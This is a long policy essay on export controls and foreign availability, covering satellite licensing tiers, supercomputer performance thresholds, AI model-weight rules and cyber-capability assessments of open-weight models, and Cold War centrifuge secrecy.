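A factory may have been a more important transfer at the time than finished computers. The previous year, the British engineering firm Simon-Carves had signed a $450 million contract for a plant in Soviet Armenia that might produce 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. The British government refused American requests to submit the deal to CoCom, insisting that the technology was harmless. The Bucy task force would probably have objected more to this factory than to the desktops. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before anyone could properly test the Pentagon's forecast.

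### The 2020 tiers for imaging satellites

A US rule on private imaging satellites makes availability elsewhere the main test from the start. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. The rule is not strictly an export control, because it governs how American companies operate their satellites and sell the images, but NOAA has to consider the same kind of foreign competition.

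NOAA first proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), instead sorts systems by who else can supply the same data.

| Tier | Other sources of substantially the same data | Main conditions on the licence |
|---|---|---|
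| 1 | At least one source without a US licence, such as a foreign company | A bare minimum, mostly fixed by statute |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | Tier 1 conditions, plus compliance with temporary government orders to limit imaging, and consent before taking detailed images of other spacecraft |
| 3 | None | Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary conditions that the Defense or State Department considers necessary |

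*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, in the current eCFR, defines data as "available" if a private buyer can readily and consistently obtain them. Two data products are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other. Officials compare image sharpness, the wavelengths covered and how often the satellite passes over a place, among other factors.

NOAA reasoned that it could not prevent harm from images that anyone could buy abroad. Its example was radar imaging, where licence conditions kept American companies from selling images finer than 0.5 metres while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. Loosening the limit to 0.24 metres would only have let American companies match those competitors. NOAA also thought strict US rules had arguably driven some operators overseas, in which case the rules had helped create the foreign availability that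 later made them ineffective.

For a completely new capability, the rule allows officials to act before foreign competitors arrive. But NOAA expected such technology to spread, so it made the restrictions temporary. They last one year, with up to two one-year extensions, and anything longer requires a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State. The government is supposed to use this time to protect its own activities from the new kind of imaging. NOAA eased the restrictions on Tier 3 companies in August 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Twenty-three companies had held Tier 3 licences earlier that year.

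The rule is slightly ambiguous about forecasts. In announcing it, the Commerce Department referred to data "already planned or available", but the tiers depend only on data that are already available. The difference could matter to an American company whose foreign competitor plans to launch a similar satellite next year.

### Incremental-risk and capability-based tests

Part 768 and the satellite tiers are examples of what *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) calls an incremental-risk approach. Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, wrote it three days after the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Under an incremental-risk test, officials would control an AI model only if it let an adversary do materially more than the alternatives already allowed. A capability-based test would have them control any model with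 a sensitive capability, even if other models had it too.

The argument for the incremental-risk test is that controlling something available everywhere harms American companies and their allies a lot while denying a determined adversary very little. The test would also keep controls rare, whereas a capability-based test could cover nearly every frontier model, since almost all of them can do something an official might call sensitive.

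Hoefer thinks that critics underrate the argument for the capability-based test. Because spread is irreversible, a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. This is a good reason not to demand certainty before acting, but a weaker reason to ignore alternatives altogether. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the capability has already spread, and a control on the American model will not undo that. The argument is stronger if the alternatives are also under some company's control, or if officials doubt that they are really as good.

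A capability-based test is also easier to administer because officials need to examine only the model itself. An incremental-risk test also requires current, detailed knowledge of what developers around the world can do, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have it. He expects this difference to push them towards the broader, capability-based test, whether or not it is better. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models before release under agreements with the main developers, but the government has not published a standard that links the test results to particular restrictions.

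### Measuring the gap: the Kimi K3 assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example of the evidence that an incremental-risk test would need. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published it on 23 July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

The two institutes tested the model on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and it gets credit for intermediate steps. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker hijack the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with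 about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The table's US average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
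| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it was ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of attack, so the margin of error for Kimi K3 is wider. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for triggering security alerts.

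How much one model appears to improve on another can depend on the test. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 on one set of challenges, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solutions.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) also point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore show a gap in underlying ability, and the gap between what an attacker could get from each product may be smaller. Which gap matters for an export control depends on whether officials fear that foreigners will use the American model as sold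 or that they will get around its safeguards.

The size of the gap also depends on whether an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

At a success rate of one in ten, Kimi K3 would need 22 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of completing the network attack. A model that succeeds six times in ten would need three. The weaker model is therefore more expensive to use, but perhaps not by enough to stop a government or a criminal group. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and a real network's defenders might notice the failed attempts. Repeated attempts are also less likely to help with arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 did not achieve on any task.

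### What "comparable" means when both products keep changing

A score does not show how soon the weaker product will catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British institute AISI in July 2026, estimates the lag in months. AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 was level with closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and with one released nearly seven months earlier on the longer simulated attacks. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

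Assessments of individual models go out of date quickly at this pace. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model but only a modest improvement on an earlier model from DeepSeek. Kimi K3 appeared eight months later. By December 2026, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest network, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The US government had restricted Mythos 5 and one other Anthropic model in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

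Whether this counts as foreign availability depends on which American model officials use for the comparison. If they use the model they originally restricted, a lag of four to seven months means the case for the control expires within the year. If they use the newest American model, no foreign product will be comparable while any lag remains, and the control can continue indefinitely. In June, no Chinese model was comparable to Mythos 5, but defenders of a control on it would still have had to answer Anthropic's claim about American alternatives such as GPT-5.5.

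The procedure in Part 768 is slow for a market like this. If BIS had accepted a foreign availability claim about Mythos 5 in mid-June 2026, the Secretary's decision would have been due in mid-October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that month but did not publish its weights until November. The evidence filed with the claim would have concerned older models such as GLM-5.2.

Officials could avoid some of these problems by defining comparability in terms of a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into a network of a certain size without human help. They would then test whether a foreign model could do the task reliably enough and at a price an adversary would pay. This approach fits the part of the regulation that refers to the control's purpose, and a new American release would not automatically change the answer. Kimi K3, for example, could already attack small, weakly defended networks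 if given initial access, but it could not match the US models at taking over a browser engine.

This approach works less well for an anticipatory control, because the task officials fear may be one that no model can yet do. They would then have to use the lag as a forecast. The British institute cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps two closed models made that spring. By December it judged that the gap had "broadly held", while the models that anyone could download had become more capable.

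## Setting performance thresholds ahead of the technology

A threshold in a control list determines which products need an export licence. Because it stays in the regulations while the products change, setting it requires a forecast. Its drafters have to expect that, until someone amends the rule, a rival could get the products below the threshold anyway and the products above it will be the ones that matter for weapons.

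The United States made many such forecasts about powerful computers in the 1990s. Officials repeatedly changed the performance threshold for export controls, and a team at Stanford University published a method for choosing it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined several of the official justifications.

### How officials measured a computer

In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that the two governments at first kept a list of about ten of the most powerful machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million arithmetic operations a second. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 Congress required a published definition. The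 Commerce Department's first proposal put the line at 160 million operations a second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, an early supercomputer.

In 1990 CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, adopted a standard measure of computer performance called Composite Theoretical Performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated the speed of each computing element in a machine, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the element handled, and combined the results. Because the calculation used only hardware specifications, they could rate many kinds of computer without running test programs, but the rating did not show how fast a given machine would do a given job.

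From 1996 the US threshold depended on the destination. Exports to tier 1 countries, such as those in Western Europe, needed no licence. The threshold for tier 2, which included most of Latin America, was 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The US allowed almost no exports to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The dates and figures below come from Goodman and colleagues and from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

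| Date of agreement or announcement | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | The definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | The same definition, in US regulations from February 1994 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
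| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

From 1996, military buyers in tier 3 had a lower threshold than civilian buyers, at 2,000 MTOPS. The 1999 changes raised it to 6,500, and the government dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in August 2000.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the threshold had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993, over seven revisions. On average, it doubled about every ten months for eight years. The 195 MTOPS limit became a problem especially quickly. Early in 1993, an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to raise it because her company was already building workstations that exceeded it. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500 in its talks with Japan.

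### The Stanford method: a floor and a ceiling

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues in 1995. They had about three months to do it. They began with three premises on which any control of powerful computers depended:

1. Some important military problems need such computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

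The third premise sets a floor for the threshold. Nobody can track personal computers, because dozens of companies sell millions of them through many dealers. A company that sells a few dozen very large machines, and installs and maintains them itself, usually knows where they are. The most powerful machine that a government cannot control lies somewhere between these extremes. Goodman and colleagues placed the floor at the power of that machine, or of the most powerful machine already in use in a country of concern, whichever was higher.

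The assessment of whether a machine was controllable considered its power and size, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many had been sold, who sold it and the price of the cheapest version. It also assumed that a new product took at most two years to reach a mature market. By then customers would be replacing their machines, and the original seller might not know where the old ones had gone.

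The ceiling comes from the first premise. The Stanford team asked people who worked on military applications what was the smallest computer that could usefully do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating. To be useful, a computer often had to finish in time. A missile-detection program has to finish within seconds, while an aircraft designer can wait overnight. If the government sets its threshold above the level an application needs, it leaves some machines that can run that application uncontrolled.

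Designers often used the biggest computer they could get, even when they needed much less. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the example of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter aircraft at the time they wrote, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The 1994 threshold was already above that level.

In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of research and development applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations at about 10,000, including battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles and weather forecasts detailed enough for military use. A valid threshold therefore existed, but only within a narrow range.

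The government could set the threshold near the bottom of the range, to control everything it could, or just below the performance needed for the first group of applications that it could still protect. It could also consider sales, and leave a few minor applications unprotected if that freed a large market from controls. The Stanford team recommended reviewing both ends of the range at least once a year.

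The control would lose its purpose if computers whose export could not be controlled became powerful enough for every application that mattered. Goodman and colleagues thought this was a real possibility. They conjectured that such computers could already run most military applications, or would be able to by the end of the decade. The minimum performance needed for a given problem also tended to fall as programmers found better methods.

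### The life of a threshold

The same reasoning gives a simple estimate of how long a threshold will last. Let c be the performance of the best uncontrolled product today, d the time in which that performance doubles, and T the threshold. After t months, the best uncontrolled product has reached c × 2<sup>t/d</sup>. It meets the threshold when

t = d × log<sub>2</sub>(T/c).

In the Stanford forecasts, Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to rise from 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and to more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. A rise from 4,500 to 16,000 is 1.83 doublings, which over 54 months gives a doubling time of about 30 months. At that rate, the January 1996 thresholds would last for the following periods, counted from mid-1995.

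| Threshold | T/c | Life |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers, tier 3) | 0.44 | −35 months |
| 7,000 MTOPS (civilian buyers, tier 3) | 1.56 | 19 months, to early 1997 |
| 10,000 MTOPS (tier 2) | 2.22 | 35 months, to spring 1998 |

A threshold has a negative life if uncontrolled products had already passed it when the government set it. The 2,000 MTOPS level was well below the floor in the study the government had commissioned, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials could not explain how they had chosen that level. They might have defended it as an end-user control. An exporter that knows its customer is a weapons laboratory can refuse the sale, even if the laboratory could get a similar machine from a dealer.

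The 7,000 MTOPS threshold should have lasted until early 1997, about a year after it took effect. But the government did not announce an increase until July 1999, despite the advice to review the threshold every year.

The estimate is sensitive to the actual floor. If the floor was 4,000 MTOPS, the 7,000 threshold lasts 24 months, but if it was 5,000, the threshold lasts only 15. The estimate is also proportional to the doubling time, so if performance doubles twice as fast as expected, the threshold lasts half as long.

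A government can make a threshold last longer by setting it higher, but each doubling adds only the time the floor takes to double. To last five years at the Stanford rate, a threshold would have to be four times the floor, or 18,000 MTOPS. That is far above the requirements of both groups of military applications, so the control would not have covered the machines they needed, even at the start. The distance between the floor and the ceiling therefore limits how long any threshold can protect a given application. After that, only new applications with higher requirements can justify the control.

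Procedural delays also used up some of the time. The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998 required exporters to notify the government of planned sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. The President could raise this level, but the change took effect only six months after a written justification was sent to Congress. With a doubling time of 30 months, the floor would rise by about 15 per cent in those six months.

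### What happened to the computer forecasts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration judged the 1995 forecasts a success. When it announced a follow-up study in 1998, it said Goodman's team had predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available commercially by 1997, and that the prediction had "proved correct". But this was a much easier prediction than the team's actual forecast, which put the uncontrollable level at about 7,500 MTOPS for that period and the floor at more than 2,000 two years earlier.

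GAO doubted that the floor had ever been as high as the Stanford study put it. In its 1998 report, GAO objected that the study had no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and that it argued tracking them would cost too much without estimating the cost. GAO also found the study's criteria vague, since the number of units that made a model hard to track could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

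The auditors also looked for foreign suppliers. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to those of the United States. Russia, China and India had built powerful computers, but GAO believed their capabilities were limited. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without facing restrictions.

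GAO's finding does not quite contradict the Stanford study, which was mainly about American machines leaking through dealers and second-hand sales. A machine that doesn't meet the test for foreign availability can still be hard to keep from a determined buyer. But the finding means that part of the case for raising the threshold depended on how well the US government could enforce its own rules, and the study had little evidence about that.

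Some evidence suggested that enforcement was poor. After the 1996 change, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. The number of computer licences the government issued fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to work out for themselves which Chinese customers were military.

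The ceiling was even less certain. The Stanford team had studied only American military uses, because the US government did not systematically collect data on how other countries used powerful computers. In June 1998 the Department of Energy completed a study of nuclear weapons work, which found that how much a computer helped depended heavily on the buyer's nuclear test data. China stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their own tests that May. A new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on a personal computer.

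No single ceiling could fit all these buyers. The machines that had become more useful to India and Pakistan were below the Stanford study's floor, so by that study's reasoning the United States could not effectively control them. In the follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They had difficulty finding applications that were extremely important, within the reach of a country of concern, and dependent on a controllable computer.

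#### Clusters of ordinary machines

The 1995 study had given little attention to clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together on one problem. By May 1999, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), clusters built from readily available parts had reached up to about 70,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the government raised the tier 3 threshold to 28,000 MTOPS. If clusters count as uncontrolled products, T/c was 0.4 and the threshold had expired before it took effect, whatever the doubling time.

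Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". GAO called the system of controlling individual machines ineffective.

Clusters were not perfect substitutes, however. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. The Defense Department also concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine. The State Department disagreed and thought clusters had made powerful computing uncontrollable.

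The Stanford team was right that uncontrolled computing power would grow quickly. If clusters count, it had far exceeded the forecast 16,000 MTOPS by 1999, though the team had mostly left clusters out of its forecast. A control on large single machines might still have slowed users whose problems ran badly on clusters, but GAO did not measure how many such users there were.

#### The servers that did not arrive

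The 2002 threshold had the opposite problem. President Bush's report to Congress justified the 190,000 MTOPS threshold by predicting that servers with about that performance, built with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available early that year. It named ten companies, but when GAO asked them in May 2002, only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some did not plan to make one.

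The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher threshold. Defense Department officials told GAO that industry representatives had expected these servers to flood the market. Commerce officials did not formally assess foreign availability because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

GAO thought that raising the threshold early would let countries of concern buy machines they had had difficulty building themselves. The government had also raised it without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international forum that coordinates such controls. State Department officials said this could make agreement on other controls harder to reach.

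### A new measure in 2006

By then, many experts thought the unit of measurement was as much of a problem as the threshold. The MTOPS formula counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors performed for video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this could overstate those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers and had greater military significance.

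The United States and Japan proposed a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance, and the Wassenaar members accepted it in December 2005. For a machine with n processors, it is

APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>,

where R is a processor's peak rate of arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions of operations a second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops. The new threshold for tier 3 was 0.75.

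The treatment of clusters had a larger effect than the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that exporters should rate a cluster on a standard network, such as Ethernet, as if it were only its fastest single computer. In one example, that computer has four processors and a rating of 0.00624 weighted teraflops, so the cluster has the same rating however many such computers it contains. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors of the same speed is rated at about 1.6 weighted teraflops, more than twice the threshold, because its processors communicate over a specially designed network.

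An Ethernet cluster of 1,024 of these processors would have an official rating 256 times lower than the Cray's. The difference in useful work would vary with the problem, and for some problems it would be small. The drafters had found a class of machines they could control and designed the measure to identify it. They kept the third Stanford premise true by giving up on controlling clusters, and the Bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

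Officials also continued to set some thresholds by forecast. They set the basic control level for computer software and technology at 0.04 weighted teraflops, using chipmakers' projections of what would be in production by the end of 2007. These projections were safer than forecasts for the end of the decade, because manufacturers usually plan their next chips years ahead. But product plans could also be wrong, as they had been for the Itanium servers.

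The President had to justify the new threshold to Congress by reporting on foreign availability, all potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that he had again not fully met these requirements.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's line for model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied a performance threshold to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule was meant to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 reporting order. Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size. The rule also provided for raising the threshold as open models advanced.

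The provision for raising the threshold addressed the main weakness of the computer thresholds, which stayed fixed until someone changed them. An appendix to the 1991 National Academies report had already called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, though the appendix did not represent the main panel's views.

The provision mattered because a fixed threshold would have restricted American companies' closed models even after anyone could download an open model trained with as much computation. Meta reported that it had used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model released in July 2024. Using that figure for c in the formula gives a T/c of 2.6. If the computation used to train the largest open models doubled every 12 months, an open model would cross the threshold about 17 months after the rule appeared. If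 it doubled every six months, that would take just over eight months.

If officials had always kept the line at or above the largest open model, T could never have fallen below c. The control would have worked roughly like an incremental-risk test, covering only models that went beyond what was already freely available. It would also have let foreign companies influence American export rules, since a Chinese developer could have raised the line for every American company by publishing a very large model.

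The rule drew many objections, mostly to its limits on chip exports. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed it. The European Commission was concerned that the rule restricted sales to some EU member states. The threshold for model weights received less attention, perhaps because few models were near it.

No company ever had to comply with the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the text remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. So there is no evidence of how officials would have measured open models, or how quickly they would have raised the threshold.

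China has since drafted its own rule, Announcement No. 48 of October 2026, which proposes an interim duty to register and three alternative tests for model weights instead of the Diffusion Rule's single measure. Alternative tests, any one of which can trigger a licence requirement, make it harder for a developer to escape control by keeping one figure low. They also make a control last longer, because it still serves a purpose until open models have passed all three thresholds. But an outdated test can keep harmless models under control after the other two have stopped applying to them.

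### What training computation misses

Officials care about what a model can do, and the computation used to train it is only an indirect measure of that. The two are correlated among models of similar design and date, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, much as programmers in the 1990s reduced the computing power that military applications needed.

The life of a threshold is shorter once this is taken into account. Suppose that T operations are enough today to produce a dangerous ability, and that the amount needed halves every h months. Open developers reach the ability when c × 2<sup>t/d</sup> = T × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>, which gives

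t = log<sub>2</sub>(T/c) ÷ (1/d + 1/h).

With T/c at 2.6 and both d and h at 12 months, the ability spreads after about eight months instead of 17. No open model would have crossed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold by then, so a rule based only on the size of open models would not yet have changed.

Distillation creates a similar problem, because the new model benefits from the computation behind the original model's answers while its own total may be small. Rules can count the computation used to generate the training data, but a developer that bought the answers from a competitor may not know the figure.

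A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. Many current models give better answers when they spend more computation on each question, and the training total does not include this computation. Users can also make up for a weak model by running it many times, as the Kimi K3 results suggested. Repeated runs resemble the clusters of the 1990s in that the threshold applies to a single unit, but users can buy more units. Like clusters, they help with only some problems.

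A threshold based only on computation also doesn't account for what a model is trained on, so a very large weather model could need a licence while a much smaller model of viruses would not. The 2023 order set a much lower threshold for biological models to address this. But each special threshold requires its own forecast, and officials have to know in advance which subjects are dangerous.

Finally, an inspector cannot read the training computation from a file of weights. For the most common kind of language model, the total is roughly

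6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An inspector can count N in the file but needs the developer's records to find D. A customs officer in the 1990s could usually check a computer's rating against the manufacturer's brochure.

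## Controlling centrifuges and quantum computers before they were practical

Governments have also restricted technologies that could not yet do the work officials feared, unlike the computers covered by the thresholds of the 1990s. In 1960 the United States began persuading its allies to keep gas centrifuge research secret, although its experts had no indication that anyone had run even two centrifuges linked together. By late 2024 the United States and several allies required licences to export quantum computers, which were still far too small and unreliable to break the codes that protect internet traffic.

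### Why officials feared the gas centrifuge

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent and weapons need far more, so the uranium has to be enriched first. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the lighter and heavier isotopes begin to separate. One machine achieves very little, so a plant connects thousands in a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, if connected differently, weapons material.

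American engineers gave up on centrifuges during the Second World War because the trial machines kept breaking down. They built gaseous diffusion plants instead, which were reliable but very expensive. Captured scientists in the Soviet Union, including Gernot Zippe, then began to solve the mechanical problems. As Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Zippe was free by 1956 and later repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia.

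The US government had little use for the centrifuge. A committee recommended a development programme in November 1954, but according to a paper by the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, nobody carried it out. Until 1960 the American effort consisted of modest experiments in Virginia. The country did not expect to need a centrifuge plant, and the process could not compete with gaseous diffusion on cost. But cost may matter little to a government that wants only a few bombs.

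In 1954 Brazil asked the Allied authorities in occupied West Germany to let it buy three small centrifuges from a German company. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, a history based on declassified documents, notes that these machines would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. The State Department opposed the sale anyway, and the Allies refused it. Brazil got the centrifuges a few years later, after West Germany gained control of its own exports.

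By the end of the decade, officials had a more definite forecast. Marshall (1959), the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, argued in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that the design had to be secret because an unfriendly country could use it to enrich uranium with little energy. In February 1960 Union Carbide, the contractor that managed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimated how soon different countries could produce weapons material with centrifuges. A highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden would take about five years, Israel or Brazil six and a half, and Cuba or Egypt eight with help from a more advanced country.

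Union Carbide's engineers also thought a small plant would be easy to hide. It would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for gaseous diffusion. They knew of no working cascade, but they regarded building one as a problem of plant design that a capable country could solve. The same month, Commission officials told other agencies that 20 countries could manage a plant producing enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Commissioner John Floberg pointed out that some of those countries might want only reactor fuel.

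### What the allies agreed to keep secret

The United States could not control the technology alone, because West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were also working on centrifuges. The Commission believed that West Germany's programme was the most extensive in the world. The historian Kleemans notes that in 1946 the Netherlands and Norway were asking the United States for classified nuclear information, whereas by 1960 the United States was asking Europeans to classify their own nuclear information.

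Some American officials expected the plan to fail. Arthur Hartman of the State Department warned that secret nuclear research in West Germany would look like a weapons programme, which West Germany had promised not to pursue. He also thought classification could hold back the technology and would lead German companies to suspect the United States of protecting its monopoly in reactor fuel. He preferred an international plant or joint European development. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, considered flooding the market with cheap American fuel to discourage newcomers, although this would not have deterred a government that wanted weapons.

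Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted centrifuge research classified, and in July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London. To the State Department's surprise, the Germans were receptive. Their main difficulty was that they could not legally classify research that the British or Dutch left open. Britain had already classified its own work, and the Dutch agreed in principle.

The agreement could not cover what scientists had already published. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, told the Americans that German scientists had published data on gas flow and even on cascades, but he thought the practical know-how was still worth protecting. The American classification guide therefore covered the design and operation of cascades and plants, along with new and improved centrifuges. Charles Sullivan, a State Department adviser, told a congressional committee that August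 that "what we are trying to classify are any further developments".

Word of the talks soon leaked to a trade newsletter, and in October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about the centrifuge as a cheap route to a bomb. The effort to keep the centrifuge secret had publicized it, but West Germany went ahead with classification that month, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The four governments never put their understanding into a treaty, and officials later called it a gentlemen's agreement.

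McCone had told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". The Soviet Union already had the technology and, unknown to the Americans, had passed it to China, one of the countries that most worried them.

### Delay or failure?

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together through the company Urenco. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan still had to buy specialised equipment through secret purchasing networks before it could build working machines. The technology then spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea, according to Wood and colleagues.

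States could also develop centrifuges without theft. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, summarizes the article in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* and writes that 13 of the 20 succeeded without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead reports that 14 countries needed only minimal technical and human resources.

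These counts are strong evidence that secrecy did not create a permanent barrier, but weaker evidence about delay, because a study of countries that developed centrifuges cannot show how many others the difficulty deterred. Kemp accepts that controls can force a country to spend time solving problems that others have already solved, and can keep it from building high-performance machines. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technological barrier had once been real but slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

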